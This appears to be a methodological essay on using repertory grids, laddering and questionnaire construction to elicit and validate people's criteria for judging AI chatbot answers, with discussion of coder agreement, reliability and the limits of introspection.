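The work on AI that comes closest to laddering is *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). The researchers wanted to find out which values should guide a chatbot's answers to difficult questions. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone who wanted to know what weapons the January 6th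 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what ChatGPT should consider when responding. The process took a median of 15 minutes.

People often began with a slogan or a rule. The interviewing model could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect, which is close to laddering up. It could also ask about a time they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it, and what they or that person had paid attention to. From the replies, the model wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, includes moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. The lists were meant to leave out anything that mattered only as a means to something else. The researchers reported that 97% of participants arrived at a card.

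The researchers merged duplicate cards, leaving 85 values. To connect them, GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another. In one story, a parent moves from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity after realising that the point of both was a sense of achievement. Each participant judged three stories. If most people thought the character had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 100 arrows.

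The method departs most from laddering in how it identifies shared reasons. In laddering, two raters share a reason when both give it themselves. In the moral graph, GPT-4 proposes what two values have in common, and participants vote on whether the story is convincing. The graph's arrows show that a majority judged one value wiser, whereas those in a value map show that a person wants one thing because it leads to another. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing some participants a story in which the character moves the opposite way would help measure this influence.

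Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position in the graph. They also looked at whether values held by people with relevant experience rise in the ranking. Among the 60 conversations in which someone mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, this value rose when the ranking used the whole network of arrows but slipped slightly when it used only direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it covers one value on one question, which is too little to show that the method reliably finds expertise.

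The only full transcript published shows how hard it is to interview without leading. The participant began by saying that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. Later, the model asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both in almost the same words. The model then wrote a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The model replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with everyone, although the graph is meant to guide a model that many people use. She finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", a condition missing from the card shown in the transcript.

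For a developer who wants criteria for judging outputs, the main gap is that participants never compared answers. They said what a chatbot should consider, but not what in a particular answer would show that it had done so. The lists on the cards partly describe what to look for, and the researchers suggest that annotators or a language model could use them to rate answers. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph when the paper was written. An interview could start from two real answers to the girl's question and ask participants to point to the sentences that mattered, which would supply the missing lower half of the ladder.

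## Pooling many people's constructs into one instrument

If twenty raters read the same six answers to the tenant, their grids will have the same columns but different rows. Averaging the grids cell by cell would mix one person's "lectures me / treats me as an equal" with another's "covers every possibility / leaves gaps", just because both contrasts came first in their interviews. A developer who wants hundreds of people to answer the same questions has to combine the twenty sets of rows into one.

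One shortcut is to stack everyone's rows in a single table and look for rows with similar ratings. In *The User Repertory Grid Technique to Crowdsourced User Research Analysis*, 26 people each gave ten usable constructs about summaries of five user interviews. The software could not handle all 260, so the researchers plotted only each person's first construct and merged duplicates, which left 19. Stacking finds constructs that sort the answers the same way, but these don't always mean the same thing. If the longest answer to the tenant is also the rudest, "padded / concise" and "rude / polite" will look like one construct, so people have to read the constructs and decide which belong together.

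Researchers usually sort the constructs into categories, check that different people sort them the same way, select some, and turn those into rating scales. A large group then uses the scales, and a new group repeats the ratings to see whether the results hold.

### Sorting constructs into categories

In the simplest method that Green (2004) describes in *Personal Construct Psychology and Content Analysis*, a researcher cuts up the grids so that each construct is on its own slip of paper, then groups similar ones. A second person sorts the same slips, and the two negotiate any differences. The resulting categories stay close to what people said, but another team might produce different ones.

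Researchers can also use a ready-made scheme. Landfield published one with 32 categories in 1971, and Feixas and colleagues published one in 2002 with 45 subcategories under six headings. The headings are ranked, with moral constructs at the top, and a construct that fits two headings goes under the higher one. Ready-made schemes are easier for others to reuse, but Feixas and colleagues designed theirs only for psychological constructs, so it has no obvious place for "gives me a letter I can send". A developer could instead use an existing rubric as the scheme and set aside the constructs that fit none of its criteria. Those constructs would show what the rubric misses, as long as coders don't force constructs into the nearest criterion.

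Coders need more than the words on the slip, because raters may use the same words to mean different things. Kelly warned clinicians not to presume "that the client agrees with the dictionary". The opposite pole, the ratings and the rater's explanation help to show what she meant. Constructs such as "easy / powerful" fit no single category, and the interviewer should have asked the rater to split them.

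*Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction* grouped 266 constructs about Siri, Alexa and a human partner into eight themes. Three researchers first labelled every construct separately, guided by the participants' explanations and ratings. Two of them and two new researchers then compared the constructs with one another until they had settled on the themes. Finally, two coders assigned each construct to a theme.

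| Theme | Constructs | Coders agreed on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 72 | 96% | opinionated / non-judgmental |
| Interpersonal connection | 48 | 83% | emotional / cold |
| Linguistic content | 41 | 51% | colloquial / formal |
| Performance and capabilities | 27 | 63% | slow / fast to respond |
| Conversational interactivity | 24 | 88% | two-way / one-way |
| Identity and role | 21 | 100% | no agenda / agenda |
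| Vocal qualities | 17 | 65% | enthusiasm / monotonous |
| Allowances the user has to make | 13 | 85% | patience / impatience |

The remaining three constructs were miscellaneous. The coders had the most trouble with linguistic content, which covered the length, politeness and formality of what each partner said. This theme is also the closest to what people notice in written AI answers. A developer who pools constructs about such answers will probably need narrower categories that separate length from politeness.

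### Measuring agreement between coders

Agreement on 80% of constructs can be a good result or a poor one, depending on how often the coders would have agreed by chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 constructs into four categories, and each coder puts 25 in each category. If they sorted at random, the chance of both putting a given construct in the first category would be 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%. Over all four categories, they would agree 25% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the coders' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.73.

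Now suppose there are only two categories and each coder puts 80% of the constructs in the same one. They would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.38. Green notes that many grid studies report only the raw percentage.

In the study of voice assistants, the two coders agreed on about 214 of the 266 constructs, also 80%. Their kappa was 0.76, slightly higher than in the first example because having more categories made chance agreement less likely. However, the coders seem to have discussed their disagreements and revised their codes before the researchers calculated this figure. Kappa from before the discussion would better indicate whether a stranger could apply the themes.

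Agreement often drops when new coders take over or the data change. Green wrote a scheme with 19 categories for a study of how mental health professionals judge whether patients in secure hospitals are ready for release. Three coders who tested it on ten grids reached a kappa of 0.82, but three others who coded all 316 constructs reached 0.73. Harter used Landfield's scheme and obtained an average of 0.72 on Landfield's own constructs and 0.65 on new ones. Even these figures overstate agreement, because Harter had dropped three other coders as unreliable.

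Feixas and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.95 alongside raw agreement of 87%, which Green calls somewhat surprising. The two figures can't both come from the same codes, because kappa corrects raw agreement for chance, and that correction can never raise the score. A developer who sees such figures should ask how the researchers calculated them.

Colleagues make poor second coders because they know what the project hopes to find. Jankowicz (2004), in *Honey's content analysis technique*, recommends that two people code independently, agree on clearer definitions and then code everything again. Jankowicz considers a reliability of at least 0.90 achievable for sets of 200 to 400 constructs if coders take some care over definitions. Green suggests that a more rigorous test in the study of patients' release would have been to refine the scheme and give it to new coders.

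### Choosing which constructs to keep

Keeping only the largest categories may leave out important criteria, because the ones people mention most often aren't always the ones that matter most to them. In the study of user interviews, 60% of the constructs concerned personality and only 8% concerned qualifications, yet people tended to bring up qualifications earlier, which the researchers treated as a sign of importance. It is a weak sign, since the order may also depend on which summaries people compared first.

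In 1979, Peter Honey proposed a method, drawn from management consultancy, that uses each person's own ratings to assess their constructs. Everyone rates the elements on one supplied construct that sums up the topic, such as "overall, a more effective boss / a less effective boss". The researcher then checks how closely each person's ratings on their own constructs match their ratings on the supplied one. For AI answers, the overall liking score can serve as the supplied construct.

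In the invented grid of six answers to the tenant, the rater's scores for "treats me as an equal" differ from her liking scores by 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, a total of 2. Because the direction of the poles is arbitrary, the researcher also reverses the liking scores, so that 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2, and repeats the sum, which gives 14. The construct's score is the difference between the two totals, 12. "Tells me the next step" scores 8 and "says what it does not know" scores 6, the same order as their correlations with her liking, ignoring the minus sign.

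Some people's ratings closely follow their overall judgement on almost every construct, and other people's on hardly any. In *A novel use of Honey's aggregation approach*, Rojon, McDowall and Saunders (2019) therefore ranked each person's constructs separately by how closely the ratings followed the overall judgement, then divided them into thirds. The 317 constructs came from interviews with 25 managers and professionals about people they had worked with. The researchers planned to keep categories made up mainly of constructs from the top and middle thirds, and to discard categories with more constructs from the bottom third than the top.

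Two researchers sorted the constructs independently and put only 55% of them in matching categories. A panel of five experts sorted the rest. The final list had eleven categories, with constructs from an average of 15 people in each. One category, "balancing work and life", came from only four people, so selecting by frequency would have dropped it first. Two well-known models of work performance leave it out.

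Honey's method works badly for constructs whose best rating is in the middle, such as "blunt / flattering". These will score close to zero however much the rater cares about them, so it would be sensible to set them aside before ranking the others.

### From 401 word pairs to 18

*What Do We See in Them?* (Doyle, Clark and Cowan, 2021) later used the 266 constructs about voice assistants as the starting point for a questionnaire to measure people's "partner models", their beliefs about how well a dialogue partner can communicate. The researchers had recruited 24 people for the grid study but left out three who could not complete their grids unaided. The remaining 21 supplied 246 different word pairs.

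To avoid missing anything, the researchers reviewed 75 existing questionnaires and took another 155 pairs from them. Most of the questionnaires used statements rather than pairs, so the researchers took words from the statements, such as "pleasant" from "The system was pleasant", and found their opposites elsewhere in the questionnaire or in a thesaurus. Users did not choose the opposites of these words.

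The lead researcher cut the 401 pairs to 127 by removing duplicates, unclear pairs and pairs unrelated to the topic, and simplified others, such as shortening "responsive or adaptive / rigid or fixed response" to "adaptive / fixed". Of the 127 pairs, 88 came from users. Two experts then judged separately whether each pair was relevant to partner models. They agreed to keep 24 and reject 26, and discussed the other 77 with the lead researcher. They kept 27 of these, for a total of 51.

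Next, 390 people rated their most-used voice assistant from memory on all 51 pairs, using a seven-point scale. The researchers excluded 34 people whose repetitive answers suggested they weren't paying attention, leaving 356. They then removed 14 pairs whose average correlation with the others was below 0.15 and ran a principal component analysis on the remaining 37.

The researchers compared the components with those from 1,000 simulated data sets and kept the three that were larger than the simulated ones. They call these factors, meaning the dimensions behind a set of ratings. They then removed another 14 pairs that were only weakly related to the factors or were related to more than one. The remaining 23 pairs formed three groups: competence and dependability (12 pairs), human-likeness (7) and flexibility (4). Together the factors accounted for 49% of the variation in the ratings.

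Searching one group's ratings for patterns will turn up some that are peculiar to that group. In *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*, Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether the three factors also fitted new ratings. In a first test with 117 people from the earlier survey, the 23 pairs missed three of the researchers' five cutoffs for a good fit. The researchers removed five pairs, one at a time, until the fit improved. Because they had used these ratings to choose which pairs to drop, they needed another sample to test the remaining 18.

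| Factor | Word pairs in the final questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Competence and dependability | competent / incompetent, dependable / unreliable, capable / incapable, consistent / inconsistent, reliable / uncertain, expert / amateur, efficient / inefficient, precise / vague, cooperative / uncooperative |
| Human-likeness | human-like / machine-like, life-like / tool-like, warm / cold, empathetic / apathetic, personal / generic, social / transactional |
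| Flexibility | flexible / inflexible, interpretive / literal, spontaneous / predetermined |

### How well the questionnaire works

The new sample had 254 people, and the researchers excluded 22 of them for inattentive answers. The table compares the results for the 18 pairs with the researchers' own cutoffs.

| Measure | What it assesses | Cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | improvement over a model in which no pairs are related | above 0.90 | 0.89 |
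| TLI | the same, with a penalty for complexity | above 0.90 | 0.87 |
| SRMR | typical gap between the actual correlations and those the model predicts | below 0.08 | 0.09 |
| RMSEA | misfit relative to the model's complexity | below 0.08 | 0.07 |

Only RMSEA met its cutoff, though the others were close. Doyle and colleagues recommend the 18-pair version because it fitted better than the 23-pair version, whose CFI was 0.83. But the longer version had already failed, so improving on it is weak evidence of good fit, and the three factors are best treated as a reasonable approximation.

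The researchers also checked whether the pairs within each factor measure the same thing. They used Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as people's ratings on a set of items move together more closely. Alpha was 0.88 for competence, 0.73 for human-likeness and only 0.47 for flexibility. Doyle and colleagues attribute the low figure to flexibility having just three pairs, since alpha tends to rise with the number of items. That explains part of the gap between flexibility and competence, which has nine pairs. But nine pairs related as weakly as the flexibility pairs would still have an alpha of only about 0.73, so the flexibility pairs are also less closely related to each other than the competence pairs are. The flexibility score is therefore not reliable enough for a developer to draw conclusions from it alone.

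To test whether scores were stable, 106 people filled in the questionnaire three times. Their total scores correlated at 0.66 over the first twelve weeks and 0.77 over the next four. The researchers also report an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between repeated scores, of 0.86. This is for the average of all three rounds, which is less noisy than a single round. The equivalent for a single round is 0.86 / (3 − 2 × 0.86), or about 0.67, which is the relevant figure for a developer who plans to ask people once. The researchers had lost the codes that linked each person's questionnaires and had to match them by age, occupation and other details, so a few matches may be wrong. These results don't show whether people would come up with the same constructs in a second interview.

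A further comparison raises doubts about how much the interviews added. Scores on the largest factor, competence and dependability, correlated at 0.76 with accuracy scores on an older usability questionnaire, which was one of the sources of the 155 supplied pairs. This factor therefore overlaps heavily with something researchers could already measure. Human-likeness and flexibility correlated with the accuracy scores at only 0.26 and 0.23, so they are the most distinctive parts of the new questionnaire.

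The HRI Scale Database's *Partner Modeling Questionnaire (PMQ)* page rates the questionnaire 69% for meeting nine of thirteen guidelines for developing a scale. One guideline it missed calls for ten people per initial item, which would have meant 510 people. The other three it missed concern reporting, such as listing all the initial items. The questionnaire now also exists in German and Japanese.

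The questionnaire isn't ready for rating AI answers. Doyle and colleagues designed it for assistants that speak, and say it needs testing on text chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each person also rated only one assistant, so the factors describe how people's opinions differ rather than how answers differ. Someone pleased with Siri may call it competent, efficient and precise without having noticed three separate qualities. To build a scale for answers, a developer should have each rater score several answers, then subtract that rater's own average on each word pair before looking for factors. This removes differences in how generous raters are and keeps the differences they see between answers.

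### What happened to the users' words

Some of the users' contrasts survived almost unchanged. For example, one person's "spontaneous / pre-programmed" is very close to "spontaneous / predetermined" in the final questionnaire. But although users gave 17 constructs about vocal qualities, the published list of pairs that passed the experts' screening includes none that is clearly about how a voice sounds. The experts had worked from the researchers' definition of partner models, which covered cognitive, empathetic and functional abilities. Pairs that didn't fit this definition had little chance of passing, even if several users had mentioned them.

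The users' constructs about identity and role did little better. One participant compared talking to an assistant to "a master-slave type thing", and another was aware that companies sell these products for money. "Assistant / servant" passed the screening but not the statistical analysis. "No agenda / agenda" is not on the list of pairs that passed the screening. Someone who suspects an assistant is trying to sell them something can't express this on any of the 18 scales, except perhaps by rating it as uncooperative.

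Statistical selection tends to remove contrasts that only a few people use. For example, the pair "admits doubt / hides doubt" might have an average correlation with the other pairs of 0.5 among one user in ten and zero among everyone else. If the two groups have similar averages and spreads, its average correlation in the whole sample will be 0.05. A rule that removes anything below 0.15 would drop the pair, even though it matters a great deal to the people who use it. The same rule can remove a quality that everyone notices if it is unrelated to the other qualities on the list. It could drop correct legal advice, for instance, if that were equally common in friendly and unfriendly answers.

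"Honest / misleading" was among the last five pairs removed. It related mainly to competence but also negatively to flexibility, and pairs that relate to more than one factor make a three-factor model fit worse. That justifies leaving it out of the competence score, but a developer who cares whether answers mislead people can still ask the question and report its results separately.

Some researchers object to any pooling. Rojon and colleagues quote the view that the grid is "par excellence a technique for measuring individual perceptions", but reply that Kelly also expected people to share constructs and that a careful sort can show which ones. There are also practical reasons to pool, since nobody will rate every answer on 246 pairs and comparing models requires a common scale. Doyle and colleagues accept that their analysis may have lost some of the detail in what people said, but they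 wanted robust groups of word pairs.

A common scale requires some loss of this kind, but developers can choose what to lose. It helps if they record why they dropped each construct. Dropping one of two near-synonyms loses little, but a team that drops a contrast because it fell outside the team's definition may defeat the purpose of interviewing users.

### Keeping several sets

Developers can lose less by building a separate set of scales for each group of raters. They may know the groups in advance, such as tenants and housing lawyers, or find them by looking for people whose grids or odd-one-out choices are similar. In the study of user interviews, the ratings suggested three types of user, whereas an earlier design project had created only one from the same interviews. Five interviews are too few to confirm that there were three types, but the result shows how a single average user can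 hide differences that the grids preserve.

Separate sets require many participants. The 2021 paper cites a minimum of 100 people for a principal component analysis and advice that going above 200 makes little difference. Three groups would therefore need 300 to 600 people, plus more to confirm the results. Scores on different sets also aren't comparable, because a 5 from tenants for "treats me as an equal" and a 5 from lawyers for "cites the right statute" measure different things.

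A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the same short set of core scales and add a few for each group. Developers can then compare models on the core scales and use the added ones to check whether an improvement for most users has made things worse for some. For example, they might find that tenants rate a new model's answers as clearer, but that tenants who worry about serious mistakes rate them as worse at indicating uncertainty.

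Whichever option the developer chooses, the people who supplied the constructs can check the result. Rojon and colleagues discussed their final categories with all 25 participants. In a 1995 method that Green describes, Hill showed seven people a combined map of their constructs and asked whether it covered their own views. A developer can show raters the final scales next to their original grids and ask what is missing. If several raters name the same missing contrast, the developer can restore it as a separate question, even if it fits none of the factors.

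## Checking that the results are reliable and valid

Reliability is how closely results agree when a researcher repeats the procedure, for example whether raters name the same contrasts in a second interview. Validity is whether the results capture what they are supposed to capture, in this case the qualities that lead a rater to prefer one answer to another. Results can be reliable without being valid, as when a rater gives the same wrong explanation every time. Stable scores on a fixed questionnaire, such as the one about voice assistants, don't show that the contrasts raters name in interviews are reliable or valid.

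Grids and ladders can be reliable in several senses. A rater may name the same constructs in a second interview, or give the same ratings when she reuses her old constructs. A summary measure of her grid, such as the share of variation that the first component accounts for, may stay the same. Her ladders may lead to the same reasons in a questionnaire as in an interview. Any of these can hold without the others. For example, a rater could replace every construct in her grid, and the first component could still account for most of the variation.

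### Whether the same constructs come back

*The Repertory Grid*, a doctoral thesis by Yorke (1983), describes much of the early evidence. In 1951 Hunt had students compare people they knew, chosen to fit two different lists of roles. About 70% of a student's constructs were common to both lists. In 1961 Fjeld and Landfield repeated the interview after two weeks and found correlations near 0.80 between the two sets of constructs, whether or not students compared the same people both times. These results are encouraging for developers, who usually want a rater's criteria to apply to answers the rater hasn't seen yet.

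However, 70% is hard to judge without a baseline. If most students describe their acquaintances as friendly or clever, one student's second list will also overlap with another student's first. A developer who repeats the interviews should count how many of a rater's first constructs reappear in the second interview, and how many match a different rater's. If the two figures are close, the constructs may be stable only because everyone uses them. The people who do the matching shouldn't know which lists came from the same rater, and their agreement should be checked like that of any other coders.

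A construct may be missing from the second interview because the rater's thinking has changed, rather than because of an error. Kelly saw people as constantly changing, so Yorke argues that researchers who accept Kelly's theory shouldn't expect very high reliability. The interview itself can also change people's thinking. Some of the science teachers Yorke interviewed said that the grid made them think in new ways about their work, and Reid suggested in 1976 that grids are as likely to cause such changes as to measure them. Raters' views may also change if they use a chatbot during the two weeks between interviews.

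At the end of the second session, the interviewer can show the rater both lists and ask about any constructs missing from the second. If she still cares about one but didn't think of it, the second interview failed to elicit it. If she no longer cares about it, her criteria have probably changed.

### Whether the ratings hold

AI answers have an advantage over acquaintances as elements because the text is the same at the second session. A rater who changes her score has changed her mind, read the answer differently, forgotten what her construct meant or made a mistake. Fjeld and Landfield's participants judged 15 acquaintances on 15 of their own constructs. For each judgment, they could choose either pole, say that they couldn't decide, or say that the construct didn't apply. Two weeks later, they gave the same response 83% of the time.

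Grids with longer scales need a measure that reflects the size of each change. Yorke added up the changes in a person's ratings, divided the total by the largest change possible, and subtracted the result from 1, so an index of 1 means that no rating changed. The largest possible change depends on the first ratings, because on a five-point scale a 5 can move by up to four points but a 3 by only two. Suppose the tenant's rater, who gave the six answers 5, 4, 2, 1, 4 and 2 on "treats me as an equal", later gives them 4, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. Her ratings have moved by 3 points out of a possible 20, so the index is 1 − 3/20, or 0.85. This overstates her consistency, because filling in the second row at random would give an index of 0.52 on average.

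Fourteen new science teachers rated aspects of their work and repeated the ratings by post about four days later. The median index was 0.75. At the end of the school year, eleven of them did the same with a new set of constructs, and the median was 0.81. If random ratings would score about 0.5, the first median was only about halfway between random and perfect, and the second was slightly closer to perfect.

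Ratings were steadier when teachers judged particular pupils. The median index was 0.87 for nine teachers who rated pupils and 0.83 for seven who rated specific teaching situations. For four who rated general situations, the index was as low as 0.55. The index for AI answers may be closer to the one for pupils, since an answer is a specific thing the rater can reread. But a long answer with a good opening and a poor ending may be more like a general situation, because the rater has to decide which part to judge.

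Poorly worded constructs also make ratings less stable. A student teacher in a 1977 study by Pope couldn't remember what some of the short labels had meant. Resnick and Landfield found in 1961 that people rated less consistently on constructs whose poles were not ordinary opposites. The remedy is to keep the rater's explanation and an example sentence next to each pole and show her both at the second session.

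Mistakes can also look like changes of mind. When ten teachers rated pupils again after a week, one apparently reversed the poles of a construct. That one row reduced a common measure of consistency, which compares the relationships between constructs at the two sessions, from 0.96 to 0.50. Yorke's index, which compares the ratings one by one, fell only from 0.89 to 0.84. Researchers should therefore check for reversed rows before concluding that a rater's views have changed substantially.

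### Whether summary measures hold

Some researchers reduce a grid to a single number, such as intensity, which is based on the squared correlations between constructs and is high when a person's constructs are closely related. Smith (2000), in *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, interviewed 20 primary school teachers three times over a year. The correlation between the teachers' first and last scores was 0.87 for intensity and 0.73 for the share of variation due to the first component. The pattern of relationships between constructs was also fairly stable, at 0.77.

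In 1992 Feixas and colleagues had 82 Catalan and American participants complete grids on four occasions. Most summary measures correlated at around 0.85 between occasions up to a month apart. But the participants' constructs became more closely related with each repetition, perhaps because the participants were getting used to the task. A developer who interviews the same raters every month could mistake this change for an effect of a new model.

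Older studies found lower figures. Yorke puts the typical stability of grid measures at about 0.60, with very large differences between people. In a two-week study by Mair and Boyd, individual figures ranged from −0.56 to 0.93. In a 1976 study, Sperlinger measured how far people placed others from themselves in two grids about eight months apart. For the 18 people who completed both grids, the average individual correlation was 0.57, and four people's correlations were close to zero. Researchers often quote a figure of 0.95 from this study, but it compares group averages, which can hide differences between people.

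Most of these studies asked people to judge other people. Bannister and Mair (1968) also had participants rank everyday objects on six supplied physical attributes. After six weeks, the relationships between the attributes were almost unchanged, at 0.93. For photographs of strangers, ranked on personal qualities, the figure was 0.86 in one study and 0.56 in another. The tone of an AI answer is probably more like a stranger's character than an object's size, so the figure for objects is too high for most of the constructs that raters use. The two-week triads study used concepts from open science, which are closer to texts, but its participants did not name any constructs.

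Supplied constructs may be more stable than elicited ones. Gathercole and colleagues found this among 53 people in 1970, but psychiatric patients used the supplied constructs and everyone else used their own, so the difference in stability could be due to the people rather than the constructs.

A stable score can still be hard to interpret. Smith found correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 between intensity and the first component's share of the variation, whereas *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* reports only 0.25 for the 82 participants in the 1992 study. Different calculations may account for some of the difference. If a researcher calculates the components from the correlations between constructs, the two measures use the same information and should nearly always agree, but this doesn't hold for other ways of calculating components. Yorke also describes a modified score for the complexity of people's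 thinking that was stable among 37 managers (0.82) but had almost no correlation with the original score (0.08).

There is also no good evidence that these numbers identify better judges. Herrán-Alonso, Winter and colleagues (2025), in *Indicators of Event Integration in Repertory Grids and Ladders*, note that researchers have not firmly established the validity of such scores against outside criteria. In their survey of 101 students in the UK, those with higher intensity had made somewhat better sense of stressful events during the COVID-19 pandemic or reported better wellbeing. That is no reason for a developer to prefer raters with high intensity. For judging AI outputs, the stability of a rater's constructs and ratings matters more than the stability of her summary scores.

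### Whether ladders come back

Research on laddering has mostly tested the method's assumptions or compared its formats, rather than checking whether one person produces the same ladder twice. Neimeyer (2001), in *Snakes versus ladders*, analysed laddering interviews with 103 university students. Constructs near the top of a ladder took longer to express, and students found them harder to put into words but considered them more important. They also concerned purpose and meaning more often, while constructs lower down tended to concern attitudes and interests. This supports the claim that asking "why" leads to more abstract and important constructs, but it doesn't show that those constructs had influenced any decision.

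In *A comparison of three laddering techniques*, Russell, Busson and colleagues (2004) studied how mothers choose breakfast for their children. They interviewed 49 mothers, gave 46 a paper questionnaire and had 45 use a computer. All three groups mentioned similar constructs, but the interviews produced more links between levels, while the questionnaires produced more ladders when the researchers left values out. The researchers think this is because an interview requires people to recall their reasons, whereas a questionnaire lets them recognise reasons.

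They also found the map from the interviews hard to interpret and questioned using interviews to give a concise account of a complex food choice. This counts against the usual advice to start with soft laddering, at least for developers who want a simple map. The constructs were similar across the three groups, which suggests that developers can be more confident about which reasons come up than about how the map links them.

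The direction of those arrows is also in doubt. If an interviewer only asks why each thing matters, people have no chance to say that two things lead to each other. van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, tested two sets of data for links in both directions and found that they tended to be symmetrical. They also cite a study of weight loss in which people linked physical appearance to self-esteem about as often as the reverse. An interviewer can ask about the most important links in reverse and, if the rater agrees with both directions, record the link without a direction.

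Researchers still disagree about whether means-end chains form a hierarchy. Phillips and Reynolds reviewed studies with conflicting conclusions and, after reclassifying the content codes, attributed the conflict to studies that had broken the method's assumptions. If the hierarchy depends on how researchers code the answers, a developer should have a second team code some of the ladders before relying on the map.

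### Whether raters know why they choose

Even constructs that a rater repeats every time may have little influence on their choices. Kilwinger and van Dam distinguish three ways a quality can be important: it can come to mind easily (salience), relate to a person's values (relevance), or affect what they choose (determinance). Grids are best at finding salient qualities, and ladders connect those qualities to values, but neither directly measures whether a quality affects choices.

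A person's grid can leave out something that matters a great deal to them. Yorke's science teachers were in a probationary year, which they risked failing if they couldn't control a class. Yet only two of their 27 grids included a construct about discipline. One of the two came from a teacher who could hear a noisy class next door during the interview. His grid at the end of the year contained nothing about discipline, although he had just taken a pupil to the deputy head for punishment. The teachers may not have thought discipline was part of the topic. Similarly, a rater who never mentions accuracy may assume that the interviewer is only asking about style.

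A more serious objection is that people can't report what drives their judgements. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a judgement by giving a plausible theory of why someone would make it, and that an outsider could give the same theory.

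Nisbett and Bellows tested this in a related experiment, comparing participants who judged a job applicant with observers who only guessed what would influence such a judgement. The participants' explanations resembled the observers' guesses and, for most judgements, were a poor guide to what had influenced the participants. But participants were accurate about what influenced their view of the applicant's intelligence. People may therefore explain their judgements well when there are widely shared rules for making them.

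People may also defend choices they never made. In a 2005 study of this effect, called choice blindness, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many gave reasons for choosing the face in front of them, sometimes mentioning features that the original choice didn't have. The group later found a similar effect with jam and tea in a supermarket. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps.

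Giving reasons can also change the judgement. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams correlated at 0.55 with experts' ratings, but the correlation was only 0.11 for students who first analysed their reasons. Experts' opinions are a questionable standard for whether someone likes a jam, but a later study by Wilson and colleagues measured students' own satisfaction. Students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later than students who had not.

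Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that some of these experiments asked people for information they couldn't have had. Each shopper saw the stockings in only one order, while the researchers discovered the effect of position by comparing many shoppers. Ericsson and Simon offered another reply in 1980, arguing that people report what they are currently attending to more accurately than they explain their past behaviour.

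The second reply is more useful for grids. In a triad question, the rater describes how the answers in front of her differ, not what caused her to prefer one. She can be right that answer C sounds like a lecture and answer A doesn't, even if that isn't why she likes A, and another person can check her claim by reading the answers. The objection applies more strongly to laddering and the evaluation grid, because both require people to explain their preferences.

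But a correctly described difference isn't necessarily a good criterion. If the rater chose A because it appeared first, a rubric that rewards answers for treating her as an equal would be wrong, even if A did treat her that way. The experiments show that explanations can fail, but not how often a particular rater's constructs will fail on AI answers, so the developer has to test that.

### Testing a rater's constructs on new choices

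A developer can test one rater's constructs by using them to predict choices that played no part in the interview. Suppose the developer sets aside 60 pairs of new answers to the tenant, with no answer in more than one pair. The rater picks the better answer in each pair, without giving reasons, before the grid interview so that the interview can't influence her choices. The developer randomises which answer appears first.

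In a later session, she completes a grid on ten other answers and gives each an overall liking score. The developer then prepares three lists of equal length, one of her own constructs, one of supplied criteria such as helpfulness, and one of a different rater's constructs. Someone who doesn't know her choices scores all the answers on all three lists, in random order, using the explanations and examples recorded for each criterion. If the rater did the scoring herself, she might decide that an answer had treated her as an equal because she had already chosen it. She should still score a dozen of the new answers, to check whether the scorer has understood her constructs.

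A simple way to weight each criterion is to use the correlation between its scores on the ten grid answers and how much the rater liked those answers. More elaborate methods can easily fit noise in so few answers. For each new pair, the developer adds up the weighted scores and predicts that the rater chose the answer with the higher total. The developer has to fix the weights before looking at the rater's choices.

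A second set of predictions, which counts every construct equally towards the pole the rater said she preferred, is also worth making. The two sets could differ considerably for the rater who said she preferred candid answers but liked confident ones (a correlation of −0.60). If only the first set is accurate, the rater notices qualities that matter but is wrong about which ones she likes or how much.

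In this invented result, her own constructs predict 43 of the 60 choices (72%), the other rater's predict 39 (65%) and the supplied criteria predict 37 (62%). Guessing would get about 30 right, and a list needs at least 39 to beat guessing at the usual 5% level. Her own constructs are comfortably above that threshold, the other rater's only just meet it, and the supplied criteria fall below it.

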